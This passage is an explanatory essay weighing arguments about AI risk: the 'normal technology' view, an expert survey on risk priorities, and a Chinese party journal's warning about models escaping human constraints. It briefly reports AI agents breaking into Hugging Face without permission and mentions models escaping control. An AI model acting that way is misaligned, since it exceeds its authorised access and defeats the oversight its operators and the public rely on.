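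Two of the three authors had made an earlier version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet. Their new research organisation, STABL, plans to test repeatedly whether agents can do open-ended AI research. If agents begin to succeed, that will count against its founders' expectations, whereas calling the other side a cult makes no prediction that such results could contradict.

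Their argument is stronger for AI's benefits than for its dangers. A new drug needs permission from regulators, doctors and patients, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without permission. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by making resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, central to their programme. They and Yudkowsky disagree about whether resilience would be enough against a much more capable system, and that disagreement can't be settled by examining the psychology of either side.

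Experts who worry about AI also disagree about which risks concern them most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to name the three kinds of risk that most concerned them over five years. Only 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, and 23.5 per cent chose the concentration of power. These results fit poorly with the *Washington Post*'s picture of people obsessed with a single catastrophe, although the panel was much broader than the group the newspaper described.

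A warning from China fits the cult theory even less well. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay which said that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

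An audience that dismisses the warning as the faith of a Californian subculture would need another explanation for why the Chinese Communist Party is repeating it, since the journal's editors don't live in Berkeley group houses or depend on Tallinn's money. The essay isn't fully independent evidence, because "intelligence explosion" is I. J. Good's phrase and Chinese officials can read the same books and incident reports as everyone else. The Party may also want more influence over international rules.
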